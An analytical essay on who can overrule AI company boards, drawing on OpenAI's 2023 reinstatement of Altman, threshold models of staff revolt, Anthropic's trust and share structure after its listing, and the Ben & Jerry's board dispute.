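The directors' remaining leverage was that only they could lawfully reinstate Altman and choose their own successors. During Tuesday's negotiations, Altman discussed candidates for the new board with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, which draws on a version of the messages without the earlier redactions, reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a longtime Amazon director. Neither joined the board, and Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

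Smith also called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, "too risky" because he was unpredictable. Altman disliked the terms too, but said he would accept them to save the company and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could do the same. Summers joined the board.

GeekWire described Microsoft's influence as close to a "shadow veto". That seems slightly too strong given the choice of Summers, though Microsoft clearly had a say that no contract gave it. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board did have that legal right, but on Tuesday the directors were negotiating with Altman, whose staff had threatened to quit and who had a job waiting at Microsoft, so they weren't in a good position to ignore what he and Microsoft wanted. The messages are also an incomplete record,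 since Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case.

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Summers and by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair. Altman also agreed to an investigation into his conduct. This was a concession to the directors, because earlier in the negotiations his return had reportedly depended on their clearing him of wrongdoing. Altman still got what mattered most to him, his job and a different board.

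A week later, OpenAI also announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, citing "significant progress", according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

Campbell told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a safety background, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up".

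### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the events leading up to the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed Sutskever, among others. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing him. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, along with three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the November texts.

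"Did not mandate" means only that the directors weren't obliged to remove Altman, though people often treat the finding as if it had cleared him. The directors could still have had good reasons to remove him, and a board can replace its chief executive without being forced to. The wording fits both Altman's account of a breakdown in trust and Toner's account of a pattern of behaviour that no single incident could capture.

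Outsiders can't learn much more than this, because OpenAI never released a written report. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. If the briefings didn't happen, directors who joined later may have had to take the conclusion about Altman on trust while overseeing him. Even if they did, later directors could have checked a written report against new complaints more easily.

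Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and both had joined the board under a settlement that Altman negotiated and had to accept. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he had been too removed from the process to judge the investigation itself. Altman's role in choosing his investigators did not guarantee him a favourable result, but it made publishing the evidence especially important, and OpenAI published only a summary.

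## Why employees, investors and partners obey or resist a board

On the Monday after Sam Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's directors still had the legal right to choose its chief executive. A day later they agreed to take him back. Economist Writing Every Day explains such defeats by pointing out that workers and partners can walk away and leave a board "in charge of an empty shell". The full argument has four steps:

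1. An AI company's value lies mainly in its people, who are free to leave.
2. Each of them will leave if enough colleagues do.
3. A rival will hire them on similar terms.
4. A board that insists on an unpopular decision will therefore end up controlling very little, so it has to give way.

This fits OpenAI in 2023 fairly well, but every step depends on facts that differ between companies, and a board can change some of them in advance.

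### What remains when people leave

In November 2023, OpenAI looked nearly worthless without its staff. Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI's venture capital investors could lose their entire investment if Altman and Greg Brockman left. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, called the planned sale of employees' shares "effectively dead on arrival".

An AI company that lost most of its employees would still have some value, because it would keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its customers and its contracts for computing power. A small crew could probably keep an existing model running for some months, but would struggle to build the next one. A board that wanted to slow development might accept that loss, unless the people who left went on to build the same model for somebody else.

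OpenAI had about 770 employees in 2023. By July 2026, LinkedIn listed about 10,500, according to a count in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The researchers who know how to train OpenAI's next model are a much smaller group, and a few dozen resignations among them could do more damage than hundreds elsewhere in the company.

### How one signature becomes hundreds

The claim that people leave once enough colleagues do has a well-known mathematical form. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many other people make the same choice. His main example is a riot, and he suggests the model could also apply to strikes. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

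Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has signed a letter by round *t*. In the next round,

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and signing stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody who is still waiting has seen enough signatures.

Suppose each of OpenAI's 770 employees would sign once a certain number of colleagues had signed, and these thresholds were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 769. The person with threshold 0 signs unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then signs, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 770 have signed.

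Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first employee signs, but nobody else will act on a single signature, so the letter stays at one name. The average threshold has risen from 384.5 by only about a thousandth of a signature. Someone who saw only the results would think the first workforce was in revolt and the second was content, although 769 of the 770 people have the same thresholds in both.

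Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer individuals' preferences from a group's behavior. The letter that nearly all OpenAI staff signed is therefore weak evidence that nearly all of them felt the same way.

Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of acting,

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

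where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the share who have already acted (both in percent), and a smaller *m* means more randomness. If we apply this to the 770 with *m* = 0.2, one of the values they used, each person who is waiting for a second signature has about a 49% chance of signing anyway. The letter is then very unlikely to stop at one name. In their simulations a little randomness removed most of the model's sensitivity to single individuals. It could also start a cascade in a group where nobody had been willing to go first, and these effects grew with the size of the group.

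A board therefore can't count on a lucky gap in its employees' thresholds. Both works rely on models rather than measurements of real workforces, but they suggest that a board has its best chance early. Persuading the next ten people to wait a day may be enough to stop a letter with three signatures, but it makes almost no difference to one with 500.

OpenAI's board announced its decision on a Friday afternoon. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor interviewed in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), said this left no time for conversations that might have reassured employees. They spent the weekend talking to one another instead.

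People can respond only to what they see, so an employee's doubts count towards colleagues' thresholds only once made public, for example in a resignation posted online. OpenAI's organisers could email a shared document to the whole staff, so everyone could follow the number of names on it. Employees of Google and OpenAI relied on the same effect in a 2026 letter about military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported their view that the government's attempt to divide the companies would work only if "none of us know where the others stand".

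A board can use public statements too. If several respected researchers announce on the first day that they are staying, some of their colleagues will probably want to see more signatures before joining a revolt. But the board would have to confide in those researchers before the vote.

### What an outside offer changes

In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the point where the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks, so a good job offer lowers it. Salesforce's chief executive offered to match the full cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and executives at the chip maker Nvidia also tried to recruit OpenAI staff, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*. On the Tuesday, Microsoft's Kevin Scott publicly promised OpenAI's staff a role that "matches your compensation", according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to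 match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threat to leave together, according to California Insider.

In an example with invented figures, an employee has shares that would be worth $2 million if the old chief executive stayed. Under the successor they would be worth $1.6 million if everyone stayed, and $16,000 less for every 1% of the staff who left. A competitor offers her shares worth $2 million. She puts the risk and trouble of moving at $0.8 million, so the offer is worth $1.2 million to her. She can't bring the old chief executive back by herself, so she can only stay or leave.

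She does better by staying until 25% of the staff have left, when her shares are worth only $1.2 million. After that, she does better by leaving. In a company of 770 people, her threshold is about 193 departures.

| Situation | Value of leaving | Value of staying | When she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competitor matches her equity | $1.2 million | $1.6 million, falling as others go | After 25% have gone |
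| She has only an ordinary offer of $1.2 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million, falling as others go | After 75% have gone |
| The competitor matches, but her company guarantees her shares at $1.3 million | $1.2 million | Never below $1.3 million | Never, if she cares only about money |

Removing the matching offer triples her threshold, but a board can rarely remove it. A company could ask a partner such as Microsoft to promise not to recruit its staff for some months after a change of chief executive. But competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff.

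The guarantee works better in the example, but it could cost about $1 billion if all 770 employees had one. The sums at OpenAI were larger than those in the example. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimated that key employees' units in the planned sale were worth at least $10 million each.

Even with the guarantee, she would prefer the old chief executive, under whom her shares are worth $2 million. She might sign a letter threatening to resign although she no longer intends to leave. A board that understood this could wait to see who actually left.

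OpenAI's directors were prepared to find out whether employees would really resign, according to someone with first-hand knowledge of the talks cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). They settled before anyone learned how many signatories would leave. Holding out would have been an enormous risk while Microsoft's offer was open.

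That offer would be much harder to repeat. Microsoft estimated its cost at roughly $25 billion, about 29% of OpenAI's valuation in the planned share sale. The Next Web reported OpenAI's value in 2026 as $852 billion, and 29% of that is about $250 billion. The cost may not have grown in proportion, and a competitor could hire only the best researchers. But most of OpenAI's current staff probably couldn't count on a single company to match everything they would give up by leaving.

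### Investors and partners without a vote

Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's other investors considered legal action, although they had no vote and little recourse against the directors. Someone at one venture fund told The Irish Times that a suit "could come as soon as tomorrow", but did not say what kind.

The venture investors could do more through the staff. Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the employees' petition, and the investor Vinod Khosla had indicated that he might fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Microsoft's offer also threatened these investors, because it would have moved the people they were backing to a company in which the investors held no special stake. Their money was safest if Altman returned to OpenAI, so they had good reason to press the directors to bring him back.

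A partner that sells an AI company's models has its own customers to serve, so it will probably support whichever leaders seem able to keep the service running. Satya Nadella testified that he had tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI's directors didn't offer Microsoft a convincing plan for this, whereas most of the staff supported Altman.

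### IZA: resistance without a rival employer

Researchers at IZA, the German labour economics institute, revolted the same month, although no competitor was offering to hire them. On 10 November 2023, IZA (2023) announced that its chief executive, Simon Jäger, would leave "in mutual agreement" with its funder, the Deutsche Post Foundation, and that Armin Falk, the head of IZA's merger partner briq, would take over on 1 January.

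In response, 678 academics, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, wrote that they would give up their IZA affiliations unless the foundation reversed Falk's appointment. Times Higher Education's *Economist quits German research institute after academics protest* (2023) reported that the academics cited allegations of sexual misconduct and abuse of power by Falk. They acknowledged that an inquiry had not confirmed the allegations and took no position on them. The University of Bonn, where Falk was a professor, considered him fully exonerated. He withdrew on 20 November, and the foundation accepted his decision "with regret".

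IZA's network had more than 2,000 researchers, so the signatories were at most about a third of it, compared with more than 95% of OpenAI's staff. The smaller share was probably enough because the network was most of what made IZA valuable and its members had little to lose by leaving. The foundation never formally reversed its decision. Falk stepped aside instead, which suggests that opponents can sometimes defeat an appointment by making the job unattractive to the person chosen.

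The foundation still controlled the money. In February 2025 it announced that it would close the institute at the end of the year because it couldn't afford to maintain it in the long term. In *IZA in Bonn is closing down by December 31, 2025! Some remarks*, Zimmermann (2025) blamed a decade of poor decisions and held the foundation mainly responsible for them. The network moved to a research institute in Luxembourg, according to IZA (2025). The researchers had blocked a leader and could continue their work elsewhere, but they couldn't make the foundation keep paying for the institute in Bonn.

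### What could raise compliance

A board can prepare for resistance, though each precaution has a price.

Before removing a chief executive, a board could find a successor who has seen the evidence and agreed to stay under pressure. The search makes the plan harder to keep secret, since any candidate might warn the chief executive. The main objection is that the insiders employees trust are often close to the person the board wants to remove, while an outsider such as Emmett Shear has no following among employees.

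The board could also prepare reasons it can publish. That takes time, because directors have to check the evidence, protect the people who supplied it and consider the risk of a defamation suit. In its internal memo denying any malfeasance, OpenAI instead told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices, MacLellan reported. That ruled out a reason some employees might have accepted. Even good reasons may not persuade people who fear for the company's survival, and the chief executive can dispute those reasons in public.

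Independent counsel, lawyers who work for the board and not for management, can find the board's mistakes before its opponents do. Lawyers in LegalTech News argue that outside advisers handle such crises dozens of times a year and can help a board predict how staff and investors will react. They had an interest in saying so, but Delaware courts also look favourably on directors who take competent advice. The board has to pay the fees and share confidential plans with more people. Lawyers also have no power over staff, and those who worry about liability may advise directors to wait too long.

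Cash reserves would let the company pay wages, retention bonuses and computing bills while investors held back. The company would have to raise that money and leave it unspent, which is expensive when it could buy chips instead. A reserve large enough to compete with an offer like Microsoft's is unrealistic. A smaller one might keep the company going for a few months, provided the chief executive's deputies can't block the payments.

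Whether to give key partners advance notice is harder to judge. Microsoft had minutes to react to Altman's dismissal. A few hours' notice might have let the board explain its plan and ask Microsoft to promise publicly to keep the service running. Thompson Coburn, a law firm, advises investors to get notice rights in writing. But with earlier notice, the board loses the advantage of surprise, and a partner that dislikes the decision has time to oppose it. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft needed only 24 hours to do the legal work for its subsidiary. A sensible compromise is to call partners after the directors have signed the decision but before they announce it, so that nobody mistakes the call for a request for permission.

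Equity terms could also stop depending on who is chief executive. A contract for a share sale could oblige the buyer to go ahead even if the leader changes, though buyers would pay less for the shares in return for taking that risk. The main objection is that the contract would protect only the shares in that sale, and the rest would still lose value if customers and researchers left.

What employees keep when they leave also affects whether they obey or resist a board. In 2024, former OpenAI employees reportedly risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign restrictive exit agreements. OpenAI replied that it had never taken vested equity away and never would, according to Windows Central. A firm guarantee that employees keep their vested equity stops managers from using it to pressure them, but also means they lose less by resigning.

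Finally, the board and a new chief executive could agree on grounds for removal, such as withholding safety information from directors. Staff might more readily accept a removal under a rule they had known for years. But negotiating the grounds reduces goodwill at the start of the relationship, and any list may suggest that the board can't act for other reasons. A list would also have fitted OpenAI's case badly, because the directors there described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single breach.

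### Would staff obey a halt?

Employees may resist a board that removes a popular leader and still support one that slows development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. A day later, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had been one of the first to resign over Altman's dismissal in 2023.

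This is evidence that many people inside these companies worry about speed, including some whose cooperation a board would need to stop a training run. Hesitant colleagues can also see from their names that they wouldn't be alone in supporting restraint.

But the signatories didn't promise to obey anyone. They called for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", in a comment that thezvi reproduces. Another, Dean Ball, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that somebody should plan for one.

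The letter's reasoning could even support resistance to a halt. Its signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A halt ordered by one company's board would be a unilateral slowdown, so a sincere signatory could still argue that it would only give a competitor the lead.

Signing also carried little risk of a conflict with management. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the signatories on launch day were anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By thezvi's count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's signed. Some of those who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it, so these figures don't show how many would support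 a halt.

Obeying a contested halt would require much more of employees than a signature. They might have to abandon months of work, watch their shares lose value and refuse a direct request from their own manager, even if the law protected those who reported violations. A better test of whether they would obey is whether they leave a training run off when their chief executive wants it back on and a competitor is still training.

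## Who can overrule or replace the deciding body

Even a decision that staff obey can fail if somebody else has an override, meaning the right to undo it. The holder may be a founder, a parent company, a group of investors or even the staff, and the override usually takes one of these forms:

- replacing the members, so that the new ones reverse the decision themselves
- amending the charter or contract that gives the body its powers
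- dissolving the body, as a board can normally do to its own committee by passing a resolution
- selling the business, or the part of it that the decision was about, to someone outside the body's authority

At a Delaware company, the most useful power for overruling the board is the right to replace its directors. The board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and it also has to approve a merger or a sale of nearly all the company's assets, so whoever chooses the directors can usually get the board to take these steps. Opponents of a decision sometimes succeed without any formal right. In 2023, three of OpenAI's directors gave up their seats although neither Microsoft nor the staff could dismiss them.

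### A founder with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, owns a fairly small part of its stock, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he can outvote all the other stockholders together. If Meta's directors voted to dismiss him, he would lose the post immediately, but he could then replace them with friendlier directors who could reappoint him. Where a company's documents let stockholders act in writing, all this could happen in one afternoon. The Gorman ruling stopped a majority stockholder in Delaware from dismissing an officer directly, but it gives a board little protection because such a stockholder can replace the directors first.

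Elon Musk has similar control at SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Directors could try to weaken such a founder by issuing new voting shares to the other stockholders. The board of CBS, the American broadcaster, tried this in 2018 against its controlling stockholder, National Amusements. It approved a dividend of voting shares that would have cut National Amusements from about 80% of the votes to about 17%. But a day earlier, National Amusements had changed the bylaws to make such a dividend much harder to approve. A Delaware judge refused to restrain National Amusements in advance, and the two sides settled before any court ruled on the dividend. It therefore remains unclear whether a board can win this way, but the board would have to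 act before the founder does.

A founder with this much control rarely has to use it, because directors know that a vote against him would fail. Other stockholders can do little to challenge his control either. The Straits Times notes that Meta resisted for years when shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

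### From Anthropic's trustees to its chief executive

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to keep its founders from having full control of the board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and the trustees choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it.

The trust holds special shares, called Class T in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The trust uses these shares to choose a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. The shares give it no part of the profits and no vote on most other matters.

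The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by its own vote, as NDTV Profit explains in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It has to go through the board:

1. The trustees decide that he should go. They don't manage the company, so they depend on directors, staff or outsiders for their information.

2. They try to persuade the four Class T directors. These directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment, so they may refuse.

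3. The trust replaces any of the four who refuse. As the only holder of Class T stock, it doesn't need to win over other stockholders, and it could probably do this within a day if it had candidates ready.

4. The board meets and votes. Four votes out of seven are enough, even if the other three directors oppose the dismissal.

Finding the candidates may be the slowest part, because a new director would have to join a company worth more than a trillion dollars and vote within days to dismiss its co-founder. Directors must also inform themselves properly before they decide, so a new director who simply voted as the trustees wished would give Amodei's lawyers a basis for challenging the vote.

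The trust also needs all four Class T votes to remove Amodei if the other three directors support him. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic says only that the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T seats, and the blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, calls one of the four seats "trickier" than the others. If someone else had a say over that seat, the trust could rely on only three of the seven votes and would need the vote of a director it didn't choose.

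During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Almost any company's board can dismiss its chief executive, including Anthropic's, although TIME attributed Altman's dismissal to OpenAI's odd structure. The important differences are in who can replace the directors and who can overrule the people who replace them.

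### The investors' override before the listing

From the start, Anthropic gave its stockholders what it called a "failsafe". A large enough majority could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew as the trust gained power.

Without such a clause, the trust would have been very hard to remove. A charter amendment has to start with the board, and the trust would choose most of the directors. Delaware law also normally gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights, and the trust held all of Class T.

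Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and described it in a 2024 forum post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trust would reach full power on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year, so the fundraising condition was likely to be met first. Starting one year after the trust reached full power, stockholders could use one route to change its rights with 85% of the voting stock.

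A threshold of 85% lets anyone with more than 15% of the votes block the change. The seven co-founders probably had about that much between them, so outside investors may never have been able to make it without the votes of at least some co-founders.

Anthropic also said in 2023 that the company and groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' duties. This right is separate from the failsafe. In an ordinary family trust, the relatives who benefit can sue a trustee who breaks the rules. A trust set up for a purpose has no such people, so its terms have to name someone else. The arrangement therefore has an ordinary reason behind it, but the public, which the trust is meant to benefit, has no right to sue under the agreement. If the trustees neglected their duties in a way that suited both the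 company and its investors, nobody entitled to enforce the agreement would have much reason to do so.

### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq two days later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic and some of its stockholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion, the largest listing on record. Anthropic now has five classes of stock.

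| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
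| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and its 50.1% of the vote doesn't shrink when the company issues more stock. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide an ordinary stockholder vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the design with those at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies. Zuckerberg can use his majority alone, but Dario Amodei has only one of the seven founder votes. Even if his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, votes with him, he needs two more founders.

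The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. At the offer price these were worth roughly $141 billion, or about 13% of the company, so the founders' control of general votes is far larger than their financial stake. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, includes Anthropic's warning that this structure could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors.

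According to the S-1, the founders' 50.1% share doesn't vote on the Class T directors, so they have less control of Anthropic than some commentators have assumed. The founders can choose the other three directors and block a merger or charter amendment at the stockholder stage, but the trust's directors can also block it at the board stage. On ordinary matters, neither side can change the arrangement alone.

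The employees' votes can break this deadlock. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The S-1's cover is consistent with this but less specific, since Anthropic mentions only "certain limited matters" on which Class E can vote. Thezvi adds that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most Class E votes are therefore likely to be early staff with large holdings, who may care more than most about the company's mission and may know the founders well.

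Outside investors have no comparable power. Public stockholders can't outvote the founders on general matters and have no say over the trust's seats. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than $100 billion, but thezvi reports that they get non-voting Class N shares. The technology companies that invested another $26 billion alongside the listing, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also took non-voting stock, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, a report on the German site finanzen.net.

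The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. When the transition ends, about a year and a half after the number of founders in the LLC falls below three, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them.

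The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Public stockholders will have more voting power, but they will vote on only some of the seats each year. The trust would not face a founders' bloc. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock leaving the trust. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions about its public benefit purpose, but someone other than the trust would choose them.

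Founders can also influence the board in less formal ways. Because the trust elects a majority of directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. A nominating committee normally looks for new directors, so trustees who wanted to replace a Class T director quickly would be wise to find their own candidates.

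### Ben & Jerry's: a board the owner could not dismiss

The board of Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, has the longest record of any board set up to resist its company's owner. When Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, explain that these directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of operations and finance, and could replace the brand's chief executive, but only after consulting the board.

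This division left much open to dispute, because some people consider where to sell ice cream a moral decision as well as an operational one. The two sides settled their conflicts in private for about two decades.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board, had pushed for the decision over Unilever's objections. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and customers who opposed it boycotted both companies.

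Unilever couldn't dismiss the directors, and the licensee needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew. So in June 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee, Avi Zinger, and gave him everything he needed to keep selling there permanently. The directors kept their seats and contractual powers, but they had no authority over Zinger, who now controlled the sales they had wanted to stop.

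The board sued within days. In August 2022, a federal judge in New York refused to block the sale because the board hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm before the case was decided, and the parties settled that December. The contract had given the directors a right they could sue over, which most advisory bodies lack. But after the judge's refusal, the directors were negotiating over a sale that had already gone through.

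In November 2024, the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking public statements in support of Palestinians. In March 2025, they also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove the brand's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the social mission, and had done so without the required consultation. Unilever said it regretted the publication of a confidential conversation about an employee's career. Stever lost the job. Even if the directors were right about his dismissal, the contract required Unilever only to consult them first, so it could probably have done that and still dismissed him.

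Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter point out that the Ben & Jerry's board's decisions can no longer affect Unilever's other products. Later that month, Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible without the need for a vote to remove them. One of the three legal proceedings between the directors and Unilever was still open when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026.

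### The argument against guardians whom investors can't remove

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, use Ben & Jerry's to criticise OpenAI and Anthropic. They call people like Mittal and Anthropic's trustees, who can override investors for the sake of a mission, "self-appointed mission guardians" and "agents without principals".

Most critics worry that such guardians will do too little, because a company that needs money has to please investors, partners and employees who own shares, and gradually puts their interests ahead of its mission. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much, for two reasons. First, nothing stops guardians from taking enormous risks with other people's money, because investors can't replace them. Second, "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure, so a company can't pay guardians for doing it well, as it can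 pay managers for raising profits. Guardians who misjudge what the mission requires therefore get no early warning and may persist until they have done serious damage.

The paper uses "double trouble" for cases in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. It counts Ben & Jerry's as one because the directors tried to end sales in Israel and the sales became permanent instead. It also counts OpenAI, whose directors put the whole company at risk for the sake of safety. Altman came back anyway, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start possible competitors.

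At Anthropic, by contrast, stockholders had the failsafe, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". It limited how much damage the trustees could do to investors. Even unused, it would probably make the trustees more moderate, since they would have good reason to look for a milder decision if they expected investors to remove them for an extreme one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that trustees who can lose their powers this way are also more likely to do too little.

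Their evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. They count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and only two that had guardians whom investors couldn't remove. Fried also has a personal link to one of the disputes in the paper, since he was an expert witness in a related arbitration, which is confidential.

Unilever's losses are also hard to attribute. Fried and Reiter write that its chief executive resigned during the battle and that it lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after investors learned of its £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which failed. The dispute with Ben & Jerry's surely hurt Unilever, but it probably caused much less than the whole fall.

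The Ben & Jerry's directors failed to end the Israeli sales because Unilever had kept enough control to sell the business. OpenAI's directors failed because the staff and Microsoft wouldn't go along with their decision. Both groups had strong protection from dismissal but very little effective power, and the bad results for their missions came largely from being overruled. If they had been able to carry out their decisions, investors might have suffered more, but the missions might have done better. The cases are good evidence that a mission's guardians can start fights they can't win, but not much evidence of what guardians do when they can win.

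Stein-Perlman drew nearly the opposite lesson about Anthropic's failsafe, arguing in May 2024 that it might leave the trust powerless. Anthropic hadn't published the Trust Agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily stockholders could change the trust or take away its powers. If a group of stockholders could realistically reach the required majority, the trust would prevail only on decisions that group didn't much mind, and those decisions don't require an independent trust. When he later read the certificate, he found nothing alarming in it, but the Trust Agreement was still secret and most of his concerns remained.

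He and Fried and Reiter agree about what an override does but disagree about which mistake is worse. If guardians are too timid, an ice cream company sells ice cream in places they dislike, whereas an AI company might release a model that its trustees believe is dangerous. If the trustees are right, the harm could far exceed anything investors stand to lose. Fried and Reiter recognise that AI could pose a major threat to humanity, but they doubt that guardians at one or two companies can help much, because competitors without guardians will rush to take the opportunities those companies give up. This is a fair point about halting a model. It is weaker for removing a chief executive who misleads the board, since a competitor gains nothing in particular when a company replaces a dishonest leader with an honest one.

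### Whether their case for Anthropic survives the listing

Fried and Reiter finished their paper before Anthropic published its new share structure, which casts doubt on the part that reassured investors. The kill switch they described belonged to "a super-majority of investors". The founders have since taken 50.1% of the general votes, so outside investors can't reach even a bare majority on those matters without them. Fried and Reiter's test is whether investors can replace the guardians, and by that test Anthropic's trustees are now much closer to the Ben & Jerry's directors, who are fully protected.

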